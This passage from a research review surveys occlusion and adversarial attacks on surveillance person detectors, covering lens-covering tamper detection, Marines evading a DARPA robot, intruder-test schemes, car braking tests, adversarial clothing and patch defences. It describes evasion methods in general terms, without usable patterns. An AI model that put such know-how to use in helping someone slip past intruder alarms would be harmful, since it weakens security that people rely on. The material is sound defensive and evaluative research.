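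Occlusion can also make a still object seem to move. ZBS decides whether an object has moved by comparing its current box with the average of its past boxes. If a person steps in front of a parked bicycle and hides half of it, the detector draws a box around only the visible half. The overlap (IoU) with the old box drops to 0.5, below the method's limit of 0.8, so the bicycle appears to have moved. An and colleagues therefore also measure what share of the new box lies inside the old one. For the half-hidden bicycle that share is 100%, so ZBS still treats it as background. Adding this check raised precision from 0.82 to 0.88 and recall from 0.78 to 0.84. Smoothing the overlap values over time, to remove sudden drops caused by occlusion, had already raised precision from 0.75 to 0.82. These gains are for CDnet as a whole and don't measure how long a tracker can follow a hidden person.

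Some researchers have attacked trackers directly. Dela Cruz and colleagues trace this work to Wiyatno and Xu, who in 2019 designed a texture that misleads software tracking a single target. Nguyen and colleagues describe it as a poster that can thwart the tracking of a person. Later attacks target systems that track many people at once. *Tracklet-Switch* (2021) makes a tracker confuse pedestrians' identities, and the *F&F Attack* (2023) causes both missed and false detections. *PapMOT* (2024) uses a printable patch to disrupt how a tracker matches identities between frames, which brings this type of attack closer to something a person could carry.

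The effect of such an attack depends on the system's purpose. Swapping two identities may not affect an alarm that only detects whether anyone is in a closed yard, because the system still reports a person. The same swap could corrupt a visitor count or a record of a suspect's movements. It could also reset a timer that sounds an alarm when one person stays too long. Dela Cruz and colleagues argue that tests should report how long errors last and whether the tracker keeps each person's identity, since a per-frame success rate shows neither. They add that attacks on multi-object trackers are still less common than attacks on detectors.

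### When the lens is covered

A hand over the lens can cause the software to report a guarded yard as empty. The person detector returns no boxes. Background subtraction registers one burst of change across the whole frame, then absorbs the cover into the background, as it would a person standing still. A few seconds later, the output is the same as on a quiet night. The system therefore needs a separate state for an unusable view, and should report a fault instead of an empty scene. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) treats a covered camera as a failed sensor whose output should not be used by later software.

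Software that checks for a covered lens is called tamper detection, although many of the causes are accidental. *A Survey of Feature Types and Their Contributions for Camera Tampering Detection* (Mantini and Shah, 2023) divides tampering into covered, defocused and moved views. Dust or growing leaves can cover a view, a camera can fail to refocus when it switches between day and night modes, and strong wind can turn a camera. Most methods compute a few measurements from each frame and compare them with values from normal operation. A cover typically removes edges and narrows the range of brightness values. Blur weakens the edges. A turned camera may record as many edges as before, but in different places, so the software has to compare their positions or match landmarks between the old and new views.

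Ma and colleagues' detector calculates the average brightness of each frame and the average difference between neighbouring pixels, which measures texture. It reports a cover when texture falls below 45% of its recent normal value and brightness shifts by a moderate amount, between 20 and 45 grey levels in their main test. For example, both conditions hold if texture falls from 12 to 3 and brightness from 110 to 75. The detector excludes frames that set off the alarm from its record of normal values. When the team let every frame update that record, the detector came to treat a lasting cover as normal.

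They compared it with simpler methods on short clips to which they had digitally added covers and lighting changes, using 80 clips of each type.

| Method | Covers found | False alarms, unaltered clips | False alarms, change of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 94% | 4% | 10% |
| Loss of texture alone | 96% | 5% | 5% |
| Difference from a clean frame | 99% | 31% | 100% |

A test that measured only how much the picture changed found nearly every covered lens, but it raised an alarm at every change of light. A test for loss of texture alone did about as well on covered lenses as the full detector. The full detector's advantage was in finding sudden changes of scene, where it caught 49% and the texture test caught 31%. The full detector reported only 3 of 80 moved views, because a new view can have much the same brightness and texture as the old one. A separate check that matched landmarks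 found all the moved views the team tried it on, but it raised false alarms on half of the unaltered clips.

Results were much weaker on photographs of real obstructions. In pictures from two outdoor cameras, the detector's cover test flagged only 20 to 39% of the images with an obstructed lens, depending on the camera and on which camera supplied the normal images. It wrongly flagged less than 1% of the normal images. An installer could therefore take an alarm from such a detector seriously, but could not assume the view was clear when there was no alarm.

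The largest public test of tamper detection is UHCTD, from the University of Houston. It has more than 288 hours of video from two cameras over six days, according to *rSVDdpd* (2021), a paper on modelling backgrounds. Mantini and Shah, who made the dataset, used real surveillance video but added the covered, defocused and moved views by computer. They later made another test in a similar way, simulating covers by replacing part of the picture with random texture. A method that counts landmarks, meaning small distinctive points, responded very strongly to these covers. Mantini and Shah warn that this may be because random texture creates many such points, and that a cover of uniform colour might not have the same effect. A hand or a strip of tape could therefore be harder for that method to detect than the test suggests.

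Ma and colleagues ran their detector on all the UHCTD video. It flagged 2 to 3% of the tampered frames and 4 to 5% of the normal ones, so an alarm on this test was no evidence of tampering. Only 22 of the 576 tampering events matched the kinds of change they had designed it for. It detected 41% of those, including two thirds of the covers. They also trained part of a neural network on video from one UHCTD camera. On later days from the same camera, it detected 89% of the tampered frames and wrongly flagged 5% of the normal ones. On the other camera, it could not detect any tampering at any threshold without exceeding that false-alarm rate, so a tamper detector evidently needs testing on each camera it protects.

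The false alarm rate is hard to judge from short recordings. Ma and colleagues' detector raised no false alarms in 9.09 hours of ordinary video, which puts the true rate below 0.33 an hour with 95% confidence. A rate just under that limit would still mean nearly 8 false alarms a day from each camera, or almost 12,000 a day at a university with 1,500 cameras, a size Mantini and Shah give as an example. Only a much longer test could rule this out.

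A lorry that passes close to the camera may block most of the view for a few seconds, and Mantini and Shah do not count such brief events as tampering. Waiting before reporting a fault avoids these alarms, but it also gives an intruder who blocks the view a few seconds before the system reports it. The system can reduce this risk by marking the view as unusable immediately and calling an operator only if the blockage lasts.

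Small covers near the lens remain a problem because they can hide a distant person while leaving most of the picture clear. The average brightness and texture of the frame may then hardly change, and Ma and colleagues say their detector can't be expected to find small partial covers. Checking the picture in separate zones, particularly around doors and gates, would make such a cover easier to notice, but each extra zone could also cause false alarms.

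## Field trials and deployed systems

Most of the people in the tests so far walked normally, posed on request or existed only as images. Someone trying to get past a real camera can also crawl, roll or pick up nearby objects. Evidence of this behaviour comes from a military game, official test schemes and public demonstrations, most of it without the controls of a laboratory experiment.

### Eight Marines and a robot

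The best-known case comes from *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), a book by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was developing a system to warn infantry squads of people approaching them. Marines spent six days walking in front of it to provide training data. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, DARPA official Phil Root then challenged them to reach the system's robot and touch it without being detected. All eight Marines who tried succeeded.

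Three of the eight who succeeded used occlusion. Two hid under a cardboard box, and the third walked behind either a fir tree or branches from one, depending on the report. Two others somersaulted for 300 metres in plain view, presenting a body shape and a movement the software had not learned. Press accounts of the book do not describe how the remaining three got through, so occlusion is documented in three of the eight successes and explains at most six.

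Scharre's explanation is that DARPA had trained the software to detect people walking. This fits the somersaults, but his account includes no controlled baseline. If eight Marines had walked upright along the same route that day and the system had detected them all, the tricks would clearly have made the difference. His account also gives no false-alarm rate, so the system may have missed people partly because its engineers had set it to report only very confident detections. DARPA does not appear to have published a test report that would settle either point.

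A DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider that the game was apparently an early prototype test in the agency's Squad X Core Technologies programme (*Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box*, 2023). The spokesperson said that detection in the next experiment "exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment", but gave no figures. DARPA (2018) describes a Squad X experiment that showed a squad could keep communicating at the edge of its network's range. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes later trials with Marines in desert and mock city blocks, which used ground radar and electronic surveillance as well as cameras, but it reports no detection rates. Neither DARPA document identifies its trial as the "next experiment" the spokesperson mentioned.

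Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not reflect what AI could do in 2023, and detectors have improved greatly since then. The game is still a useful model for a test because it gave people a goal and let them choose their own methods. A researcher choosing the covers in advance would probably not have thought of the fir tree.

### Scripted intruders

The Home Office's *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems* (2011) describes i-LIDS, a more controlled test of intruder alarms run by the British government. In the "sterile zone" test, cameras watched the strip of ground between two security fences, and the system had to raise an alarm whenever a person was in the strip. Actors entered walking, running, crawling, creeping, crouching, dragging themselves along, rolling like a log or carrying a ladder. The footage covered day and night, rain, snow and fog, and included foxes,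 rabbits, bats and insects that could cause false alarms.

There were three sets of about 24 hours of video each. Manufacturers could use two of them to develop and check their software, while the government kept the third for the official test. A system had ten seconds to raise an alarm after an intrusion began, and any later alarm counted as false. The score was a weighted version of the F-measure used on CDnet, with recall *r* and precision *p* calculated from alarms instead of pixels:

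*F* = (*α* + 1) × *r* × *p* / (*r* + *α* × *p*)

The number *α* sets how much recall counts. It was 0.65 for systems that alert an operator immediately and 75 for systems that only start a recording, where a false alarm does little harm. Suppose system A reports 95% of intrusions but only 60% of its alarms are genuine, while system B reports 60% of intrusions and 95% of its alarms are genuine.

| Use | System A | System B |
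|---|---|---|
| Alerting an operator | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Starting a recording | 0.94 | 0.60 |

System B scores best as an operator alert even though it misses 40% of the intruders. A system can also score well overall while failing completely against one kind of approach. If all nine approaches were equally common and a system missed every log roll but nothing else, its recall would be 0.89. With a precision of 0.95, it would score 0.92 for alerting an operator. The Home Office required a score of 0.7 to enter the test and kept the much higher pass mark secret, so an outsider cannot tell whether such a system would have passed.

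*Investigation of the performance of video analytics systems with compressed video* (Mahendrarajah, 2011) reports that several manufacturers passed the test on uncompressed video, but many installed cameras compress their video to save storage and bandwidth. Manufacturers could also tune their software to each camera view in the test, so the passes showed what carefully configured systems could do.

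The i-LIDS actors behaved like intruders, and the log roll would have tested a movement similar to the Marines' somersaults. But a ladder hides little of the body, and none of the approaches listed for the ordinary sterile-zone video involved a box, a board or a branch. A separate collection of infrared and thermal video did list "obstruction" among its approaches. Passing the sterile-zone test was therefore evidence that a system could detect a crawling intruder, but not that it could detect one behind a large cover.

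The scheme also had a tracking test, in which software followed a chosen person through five cameras in an airport. Annotators marked the person as occluded when at least half of the person's body was hidden, and a system failed if it lost the person for more than four seconds. The Home Office stopped distributing the videos in November 2014 and has withdrawn the guide, though it said BRE, a testing company, would continue the sterile-zone evaluations.

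### A child behind parked cars

Road safety bodies test occlusion more systematically when assessing automatic emergency braking, which brakes a car if its sensors detect an imminent collision. In a common test, a child-sized dummy moves into the road from behind two parked vehicles. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which rates them in the United States, both use versions of this test. So does the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, whose standard will be compulsory.

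| | Euro NCAP | IIHS | US federal standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed | 10–60 km/h | 19 and 40 km/h | 10–50 km/h |
| Light | day and night | day | day |
| Result | more points for a lower impact speed | points for average speed reduction over three runs | the car must not touch the dummy |

These details come from Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), IIHS's *Front crash prevention* and the eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, a continuously updated but unofficial online version of the US rule. The rule applies to most new cars from September 2029 and includes two tests for false activation. In one, a car drives at 80 km/h between two parked vehicles and must not brake sharply.

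The distances in the US rule leave the system little time to react. The child moves at 5 km/h (1.39 m per second) and crosses 1 m beyond the parked cars, which can be as close as 2.2 m to the approaching car's centreline. From a camera on that line, the middle of the child's body comes into view about 1.65 seconds before impact, when a car travelling at 50 km/h is 23 m away. If the car can brake at 9 m/s² on a dry road, it needs about 11 m to stop. The remaining 12 m gives the system about 0.9 seconds to detect the child, decide to brake and build up brake pressure.

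At that speed, a body 30 cm deep takes about 0.2 seconds to emerge from behind the parked car. The test therefore mainly measures how quickly a car reacts to a child who has just appeared, not how well it detects someone who stays half hidden. Many cars also use radar, so the result reflects the whole braking system rather than the camera alone.

Early results varied widely. IIHS's *New ratings address pedestrian crashes* reports that in the first round of ratings, a Mitsubishi Outlander slowed by 11 mph in the 12 mph child test, almost enough to stop. The BMW X1 did not brake at all in a 37 mph test with an adult, and it slowed little or not at all in the other tests. Consumer Reports' *Cars make progress in pedestrian detection* reports that in a later round with midsize cars, the Ford Fusion did not slow for the child. The president of IIHS said in that article that the child test was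 one of the main things separating the best systems from the rest.

Ratings soon improved. According to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark*, one in five vehicles earned the top rating in 2019, and nearly half of the systems tested did so two years later. The 2019 figure may count all vehicles, including the two in five that didn't offer a system. If so, about a third of the vehicles with a system earned the top rating that year. The ratings also combine the child test with tests of adults in plain view, so they don't show how much of the improvement involved occlusion.

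The US standard is stricter than the ratings because any contact is a failure. According to FLIR's *FMVSS No. 127 Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Test Report*, when NHTSA tested five vehicles in 2023, one passed all the relevant tests and the other four failed at least two each. FLIR sells thermal cameras, so it has an interest in showing that cars without them fail. Its summary also combines obstructed and unobstructed tests.

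Euro NCAP gives partial credit to a car that slows down but still hits the child. For example, a car tested at 60 km/h that hits the child at 25 km/h earns a quarter of the points for that run. Manufacturers predict their cars' results, and the laboratory checks a few randomly chosen runs. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) adds variations, such as starting the child closer to the road or swapping the larger and smaller parked vehicles. These make it harder for a manufacturer to tune a car to one fixed layout.

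None of these road tests simulates someone trying to hide, for example by having the dummy carry a board or wear a computed pattern. Euro NCAP gives credit for coping with pedestrians who have an unusual colour or shape, or who have accessories, but it judges this from manufacturers' data on real driving instead of its own track tests. The US rule requires a car to check continuously for sensor obstructions that reduce the braking system's performance, and to warn the driver when it finds one.

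### Patterned clothes and a patterned car

In 2026 two widely reported projects tested adversarial patterns outside the laboratory. The artist Simon Weckert designed a shirt in response to police cameras near Kottbusser Tor, a busy underground station in Berlin. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes standing in front of Weckert's own camera, which ran a version of the open YOLO detector. The software drew a box around Koebler that vanished when he held up the shirt and returned when he took it away.

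Weckert chose the detector and computed the pattern against YOLO, so this was a demonstration on a known model. Koebler does not mention holding up a plain shirt for comparison. The physical trials suggest a plain shirt would have had much less effect, since a board of random coloured blocks hid few people at similar sizes. But those trials used other patterns and distances, so a ten-second check with an ordinary shirt would have been better evidence.

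The police have not said which software their cameras use. Weckert told Koebler that he therefore could not claim the shirt worked on those cameras, and that he planned a new pattern for each new version of YOLO. A person who wore the shirt past the station would not learn whether the police system had missed them.

Bill Swearingen, a security researcher in Kansas City, makes broader claims for a project called noRecognition. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that he had run about 31 million tests and that his patterns could defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried. He says these include software used in systems associated with Flock licence-plate readers, Axon body cameras and the face recognition company Clearview AI. But an installed product may use a modified model and its own thresholds, so defeating the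 open-source software does not show that the patterns would defeat the product.

Swearingen and the video producer Donut Media also covered a Toyota Yaris in a pattern and drove it past an installed Flock camera. Swearingen said they had proved the pattern was effective, but the video had not come out when TechSpot reported the test on 10 August. Judging the result would require seeing what the Flock system recorded for the car with and without the pattern on the same route. Even a clear success with a car would be weak evidence about clothes, because they fold and move with the wearer.

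Swearingen has a commercial interest in the outcome. His crowdfunding campaign for patterned clothing had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August, according to the Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*. The episode also distinguishes person detection from face recognition, which tries to identify someone. A shirt that hides its wearer from a person detector may still leave their face readable to face recognition.

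### Privacy and security

Both men present their patterns as a defence against automated surveillance. Weckert objects to software that analyses how everyone in view behaves. He argues that if it flags people lying on the ground, it could send the police to someone who is homeless. Swearingen wants people to be able to opt out of tracking, and told reporters he had felt uneasy about going to a protest because cameras might track the protesters. Software can process far more video than people can watch, so footage that nobody would once have looked at can become a searchable record of a person's movements.

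A trespasser can wear the same shirt. The recording still shows the wearer, but an operator who relies on alarms may not look at it until after a theft. Police also use this software to search for people and vehicles, including in serious cases, and a missed detection could leave someone out of the results.

The privacy case is stronger in a public square, where nearly everyone the software tracks is under no suspicion and few can avoid the camera. Inside the fence of a power station, the security concern is stronger because anyone in view at night is worth reporting. A pattern that hides its wearer from the software will work in both places. It might also put the wearer at risk on the road if it hid them from a car's braking system. Neither demonstration tested this, and a car with radar might still detect the wearer.

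Keeping the software secret leaves the disagreement unresolved, because it makes it harder for Weckert to check his shirt and for the public to check the police's system. Secrecy also doesn't reliably protect the cameras, since the patterns that Cheng and colleagues computed on two public models also worked on several others.

### Misses that leave no record

An installed system logs its alarms but not the people it misses. Suppose a warehouse camera raises 50 alarms in a month and the guards confirm that people caused 45 of them, so its precision is 0.9. If 45 people entered the zone, its recall was 1, and if 90 entered, it was 0.5, but the log is the same in both cases. A log with few alarms may even reassure the owner of a system that misses most intruders.

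Some misses are discovered in other ways, such as when stock disappears or a door sensor goes off. On the road, many serious failures end in a reported crash. IIHS used crash records to find that pedestrian braking systems reduced crashes overall but not in the dark. These records are much less useful for studying occlusion, because they may not show how much of the pedestrian was visible in the seconds before impact.

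Published cases are selectively reported. A robot failing to detect eight Marines is more newsworthy than one detecting them, and an artist has little reason to show journalists a shirt that doesn't work. Developers are selective too, as when DARPA described its later success without giving figures. Counting published incidents therefore cannot establish how often detection fails or succeeds.

A site owner can get better evidence by staging entries at known times and comparing them with the alarm log. Some participants should walk normally and others should crawl or carry a blank board, along the same routes and in the same light. Offering a small prize to anyone who gets through undetected by a method of their own is also worthwhile.

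## Tests and proofs of defences

Hidden body parts and misleading patterns need different defences. Training on partly covered people helps when little of the body is visible. Most published defences deal only with misleading patterns, so they do not help a detector find someone behind a blank board.

### Learning to recognise part of a person

The most direct remedy for plain covers is to train the detector on more people who are partly hidden. Braun and colleagues' detector missed far more occluded pedestrians when trained without heavily occluded ones. Developers can film partly hidden people, or paste images of boxes, boards and hands onto existing photographs and keep each person's original bounding box. Pasting can supply covers that street images lack, such as a board held against the chest.

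Some detectors also detect body parts separately. *Semantic Head Enhanced Pedestrian Detection in a Crowd* adds a component that detects heads, which often stay visible when bodies overlap. Khoshkdahan and colleagues describe a typical hard case as a pedestrian behind a low, wide obstacle such as a car, with only the head and upper body showing. A component trained on heads and shoulders would still have everything it needs in view, but it would have nothing to detect if someone held a large box in front of their face and chest. A detector therefore needs to recognise several parts, and each one adds a chance of false positives.

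In the example images in *DensePed-Lite*, an ordinary detector's internal response merged overlapping people into one blurred shape and was weak or absent for some people behind obstacles. The new model, designed for occlusion, had a separate, strong response to each person. These are selected images, and the model's overall recall on CityPersons was only about two percentage points higher than its competitor's.

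Software can also estimate whether a person it has found is partly covered. Onyenweaku and colleagues compare two estimates of a pedestrian's distance from the same image, which tend to disagree when something hides part of the body. Their score, based on this disagreement, ranks a heavily covered pedestrian above a fully visible one about 91% of the time. It did about as well among pedestrians at similar distances, so distance does not explain the result. A system could use such a score to keep following a covered person for longer after a missed detection. But the score can be calculated only for people the detector has already marked with a bounding box, so it cannot reveal the 27% of largely occluded pedestrians whom the detector missed.

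### Finding and removing suspicious regions

Many defences against patterns search the image for unnatural regions and suppress them before the detector runs. Local gradient smoothing (LGS) weakens contrast wherever brightness changes sharply from pixel to pixel. Jedi and a similar method, IDBD, measure entropy, which is high when a small window contains many different brightness values. A window of uniform brightness has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that contains 16 values equally often has log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Segment and Complete (SAC) uses a network trained to outline patches, and NAPGuard uses one trained to draw boxes around them.

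Software can remove a patch's misleading features, for example by painting a black square over a pattern on someone's chest, but the body behind the patch stays hidden. The best realistic result is therefore about what the detector would achieve if a blank board covered the same area. That is often enough, because most detectors can find a person when only the torso is covered.

*DisPatch* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to regenerate the whole picture without the patch. The new picture may show a complete torso, but the generator has inferred it from the surroundings and its training images. Detection scores also improved on pictures without a patch, which the paper attributes to the generator and detectors having learned from the same photo collection. That gain may not carry over to security footage, which looks quite different from those photos.

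*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on 94,000 images with 94 computed patches. Averaged over 11 detectors, AP for people was 30.74 with no defence and 76.53 with the best one, NutNet. NutNet uses a generative model to find regions unlike ordinary images. PAD scored 76.12 but took about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for live video.

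NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet, which was only average at this, gave the best detection of people. Larger patches were easier to locate, yet AP for people was lower with them, possibly because removing a larger patch leaves more of the body missing. In physical tests with printed patches, PAD tended to identify people as patches and remove them. SAC carries the same risk with ordinary clothing. In the digital tests of *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, AP for people in random clothing textures fell from 88.52 without a defence to 48.46 with SAC.

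Defences that learn what patches look like also depend heavily on their training examples. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their more varied collection, which raised its AP from 4.17 to 71.29 against one type of patch that was in neither the old nor the new training data. They also tried adaptive attacks, which use knowledge of the defence. These easily bypassed SAC, but PAD resisted them fairly well because its complicated processing made it hard to calculate which pixel changes would help the attacker. This protection is weak, since someone may find a better way to do the calculation.

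### Limiting features and training against attacks

Other defences act inside the detector. At each position in the image, the network's features form a vector, or list of numbers, and computed patterns tend to produce unusually long vectors. Feature norm clipping (FNC) shortens any vector that exceeds a set length. With a limit of 2, for example, the vector (3, 4), which has a length of 5, becomes (1.2, 1.6). A related method called APE looks for suspicious regions and clips only the features there. Clipping might also reduce the effect of a distracting texture on an ordinary cover, but it adds no evidence about the hidden body.

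Adversarial training changes the detector itself. For each training picture, software computes a small change that makes the detector's error as large as possible, then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error on the changed picture. Repeating this approximates the solution of

min over *w* of the average of [max over *δ* of *L*(*w*, *x* + *δ*)]

where *w* stands for the weights, *x* for the picture, *δ* for the change and *L* for the error. In the most common version, no pixel may change by more than a few of its 255 brightness steps, so the change is invisible to people.

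Although adversarial training uses faint noise, it also helps against visible patterns, and perhaps against ordinary ones. In the clothing study's digital tests, the one-stage detector FCOS had an AP of 63.67 on people in random textures, while an adversarially trained version had 91.56. The two versions probably differed in other parts of their training, so adversarial training may not explain the whole improvement. It also does not enable a detector to see what is behind a blank board.

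The universal defensive frame (UDF) adds a computed border around the picture. Its developers train the border together with attacking patches so that it counteracts the patches' effect on the detector.

### Larger patches and a full set of clothes

Most tests of these defences used patches of one standard size. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and three co-authors tested larger ones. The standard patch is a square whose edge is 0.2 times the diagonal of the person's bounding box. For a box of height *h* and width 0.41*h*, the diagonal is 1.08*h* and the edge is 0.216*h*, so the patch fills about 11% of the box. Making the edge 50% longer raises this to about 26%.

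The team tested FNC on Faster R-CNN. With standard-size patches, AP was at least 53.01 with FNC against every patch they tried, compared with 37.30 without it. At the larger size, an adaptive patch, computed with knowledge of FNC, reduced the defended detector's AP to about the same level as the undefended one's. Patches of the same size computed without that knowledge left the defended detector's AP above 60. Both kinds hid the same amount of the body, so most of the drop in AP must have come from the adaptive patch's pattern.

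People rarely carry boards that large, but clothes can cover even more of the body. The team computed textures for a shirt and trousers on a 3D model of a person, and tested each texture on pictures with 130 backgrounds not used to compute it. With Faster R-CNN, AP was 88.52 for a random texture and 0.03 for the computed one. They then added nine defences, which covered removal, feature limiting, adversarial training and the defensive frame. AP for the computed textures never exceeded 5.97.

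For the physical test, the team printed four textures and made a set of clothes from each. They computed one texture on the undefended detector, one on the adversarially trained detector, one on the detector with FNC, and one on all three. Two actors turned in a circle in front of a camera, and the detector's boxes counted only if they scored above 0.5. The table gives the ASR in per cent, and the column headings show which detector the clothes were computed on.

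| Defence tested | Undefended | Adversarially trained | FNC | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09 | 67.97 | 78.12 | 96.09 |
| Adversarial training | 5.47 | 76.56 | 7.81 | 64.84 |
| FNC | 95.31 | 46.88 | 99.22 | 98.44 |
| LGS | 28.12 | 78.91 | 13.28 | 82.81 |
| IDBD | 25.00 | 50.78 | 56.25 | 69.53 |
| SAC | 96.09 | 67.97 | 78.12 | 96.09 |
| APE | 92.19 | 65.62 | 75.00 | 94.53 |
| UDF | 72.66 | 71.09 | 33.59 | 81.25 |
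| Jedi | 78.91 | 83.59 | 96.88 | 87.50 |
| NAPGuard | 96.09 | 67.97 | 78.12 | 96.09 |

Adversarial training reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 96.09% to 5.47% for clothes designed without knowledge of it, but clothes designed to defeat it raised the rate to 76.56%. The set designed using all three detectors had an ASR of at least 64.84% against every defence. SAC and NAPGuard had exactly the same figures as the undefended detector, so they probably failed to detect any of the clothing as a patch.

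The physical results do not include ordinary clothes, but ordinary clothes are unlikely to have caused many misses. The adversarially trained detector found the actors in about 95% of frames when they wore the first set of clothes, which covered their bodies as much as the other sets did. Only adversarial training and FNC were tested against clothes designed to defeat them. The last column shows a transfer attack for the other seven defences, and an attack designed for each defence might have caused more misses.

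The defences worked best when the actors stood side-on and less of the pattern was visible. From the front, the final clothes had an attack success rate above 80% against every defence. All these percentages are uncertain because the tests used few actors.

### Stronger training and spectral decomposition

Two later defences did considerably better against adaptive attacks, at least in digital tests. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended adversarial training by combining faint noise over the whole picture with stronger changes in a small area of some objects. It divides that area into small squares and changes only the half that most affect the detector's error.

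Training with both patches and noise worked better than training with either alone. Against a tiled clothing texture, training with patches alone gave an AP of only 1.6, and the usual training with faint noise gave 30.5. The full method reached 60.2, though another table in the paper gives 63.3 for what appears to be the same model. Simply training on larger patches made the detector worse, possibly because they hid too much of each object for it to learn from.

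Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) returned to removing suspicious regions in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*. Their filter measures contrast at several scales, starting with blocks of two by two pixels. For each block, it calculates three differences: between left and right, top and bottom, and the two diagonals. If the left pixels have a brightness of 0.2 and the right ones 0.8, the first difference is (0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2)/2 = 0.6, and the other two are 0. The filter then combines each block into one value and repeats the calculation at a coarser scale. It blurs regions where the differences are unusually large, and the detector runs on several versions of the picture, each filtered to a different scale.

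An attacker can respond with a low-contrast pattern, so the team combined the filter with an adversarially trained detector, which is less sensitive to faint patterns. The next table gives AP for Faster R-CNN under adaptive digital attacks. The patch is the type that Thys and colleagues introduced, and the two textures follow *Adversarial Texture* and the camouflage clothes of Hu and colleagues.

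| Defence | Patch | Tiled texture | Camouflage texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Usual adversarial training | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| Spectral filter alone | 58.8 | 15.9 | 4.7 |
| Spectral filter and adversarial training | 88.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |

The first three rows come from Li and colleagues and the last two from Zhang and colleagues. Their results for an undefended detector are nearly identical, so the rows are roughly comparable. Both defences had little effect on AP for people without a patch, which stayed above 95. Other detectors benefited less evenly. With PBCAT, the transformer detector DN-DETR had an AP of 56.8 against the camouflage texture but only 16.8 against the tiled one.

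Zhang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for combining the filter with adversarial training. They prove that if an attacker changes no pixel by more than *ε*, the contrast the filter measures at scale *i* cannot exceed 2^*i* × *ε*. They then assume the reverse, that low measured contrast means the pixels changed little. A plain dark board is a counterexample, because it greatly changes thousands of pixels but has almost no contrast except at its edges. The proof therefore does not guarantee that adversarial training covers everything the filter misses, and the evidence for combining the two is the measured scores.

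These results do not overturn the clothing study's. That team could freely choose the colour of every point on the clothes, while the textures in the table had to repeat like tiles or look like camouflage. With the usual adversarial training, AP was 30.5 and 39.6 against the constrained textures but only 5.97 against the free one. Neither of the newer papers reports a test against the free texture. The three studies also share several authors, so an independent test would be valuable.

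Physical evidence for the newer defences is weaker still. Li and colleagues ran their detector on four existing videos of people in patterned clothes and say only that it found them in most frames. Zhang and colleagues used 12 such videos and report an AP of 100 for both kinds of clothing. Adversarial training alone reached 99.01 and 100, so the filter could add almost nothing on these videos. The test was also non-adaptive, because the clothes had been designed against an undefended detector.

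Both papers argue that physical attacks are usually weaker than digital ones, so a defence that works on digital images should work even better in front of a camera. Jedi is a counterexample in the clothing study. It had the highest digital AP of the nine defences against the final texture, but the printed clothes had an ASR of 87.50% against it, higher than against four of the others.

### What a certified defence guarantees

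An adaptive test shows only that the attacks the researchers tried did not work. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a specified kind can hide a particular object. The proof normally covers only patches of limited number, size and position, but it holds for any pattern, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that only estimates where objects are. Each feature in the second network depends on a window of 33 by 33 pixels, and neighbouring windows are 8 pixels apart. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels can therefore affect at most (32 + 33 − 1)/8 = 8 features in each direction, or 64 of the network's 2,304 features (about 3%).

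The proof assumes the worst case, in which the attacker removes all evidence of an object from those features. If the remaining features still indicate an object for every allowed patch position, the object is certified. An attacker might still make the ordinary detector miss it, but the system would then raise an alert because the second network had found something that matched none of the detector's boxes. For a certified object, the system is therefore guaranteed either to detect at least part of it or to raise an alert. The system also raised alerts without an attack, for 1.7% of ordinary street images from KITTI. At that rate, a camera that checks one image per second would produce almost 1,500 alerts a day.

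*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) uses only an ordinary detector. It divides the picture with 30 horizontal and 30 vertical lines, blacks out each side of each line in turn, and runs the detector on the 120 resulting pictures. If a pattern is on someone's chest, one picture might show only the head and shoulders and another only the legs. The pattern is absent from both, so it cannot affect what the detector finds there.

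The software adds boxes from the masked pictures to those from the full one and merges duplicates. The certification procedure then checks every allowed patch position. An object passes if, for each position, at least one masked picture with the patch hidden produces a box good enough to survive the merging. In the standard test, the final box only has to overlap some part of the object, so the guarantee covers detecting a person but not outlining them accurately.

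Certified recall is the share of all objects that pass such a check. The table gives this share in per cent for a patch far from the object and for a patch on it. The DetectorGuard figures are for a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 0.6% of a square test picture, and the ObjectSeeker figures are for a square patch covering 1% of the picture. VOC, like COCO, is a collection of everyday photographs.

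| Defence | Test images | Patch far away | Patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard | VOC | 24.6 | 7.5 |
| DetectorGuard | COCO | 10.1 | 1.9 |
| DetectorGuard | KITTI | 30.6 | 2.1 |
| ObjectSeeker | VOC | 58.9 | 18.0 |
| ObjectSeeker | COCO | 41.5 | 15.5 |

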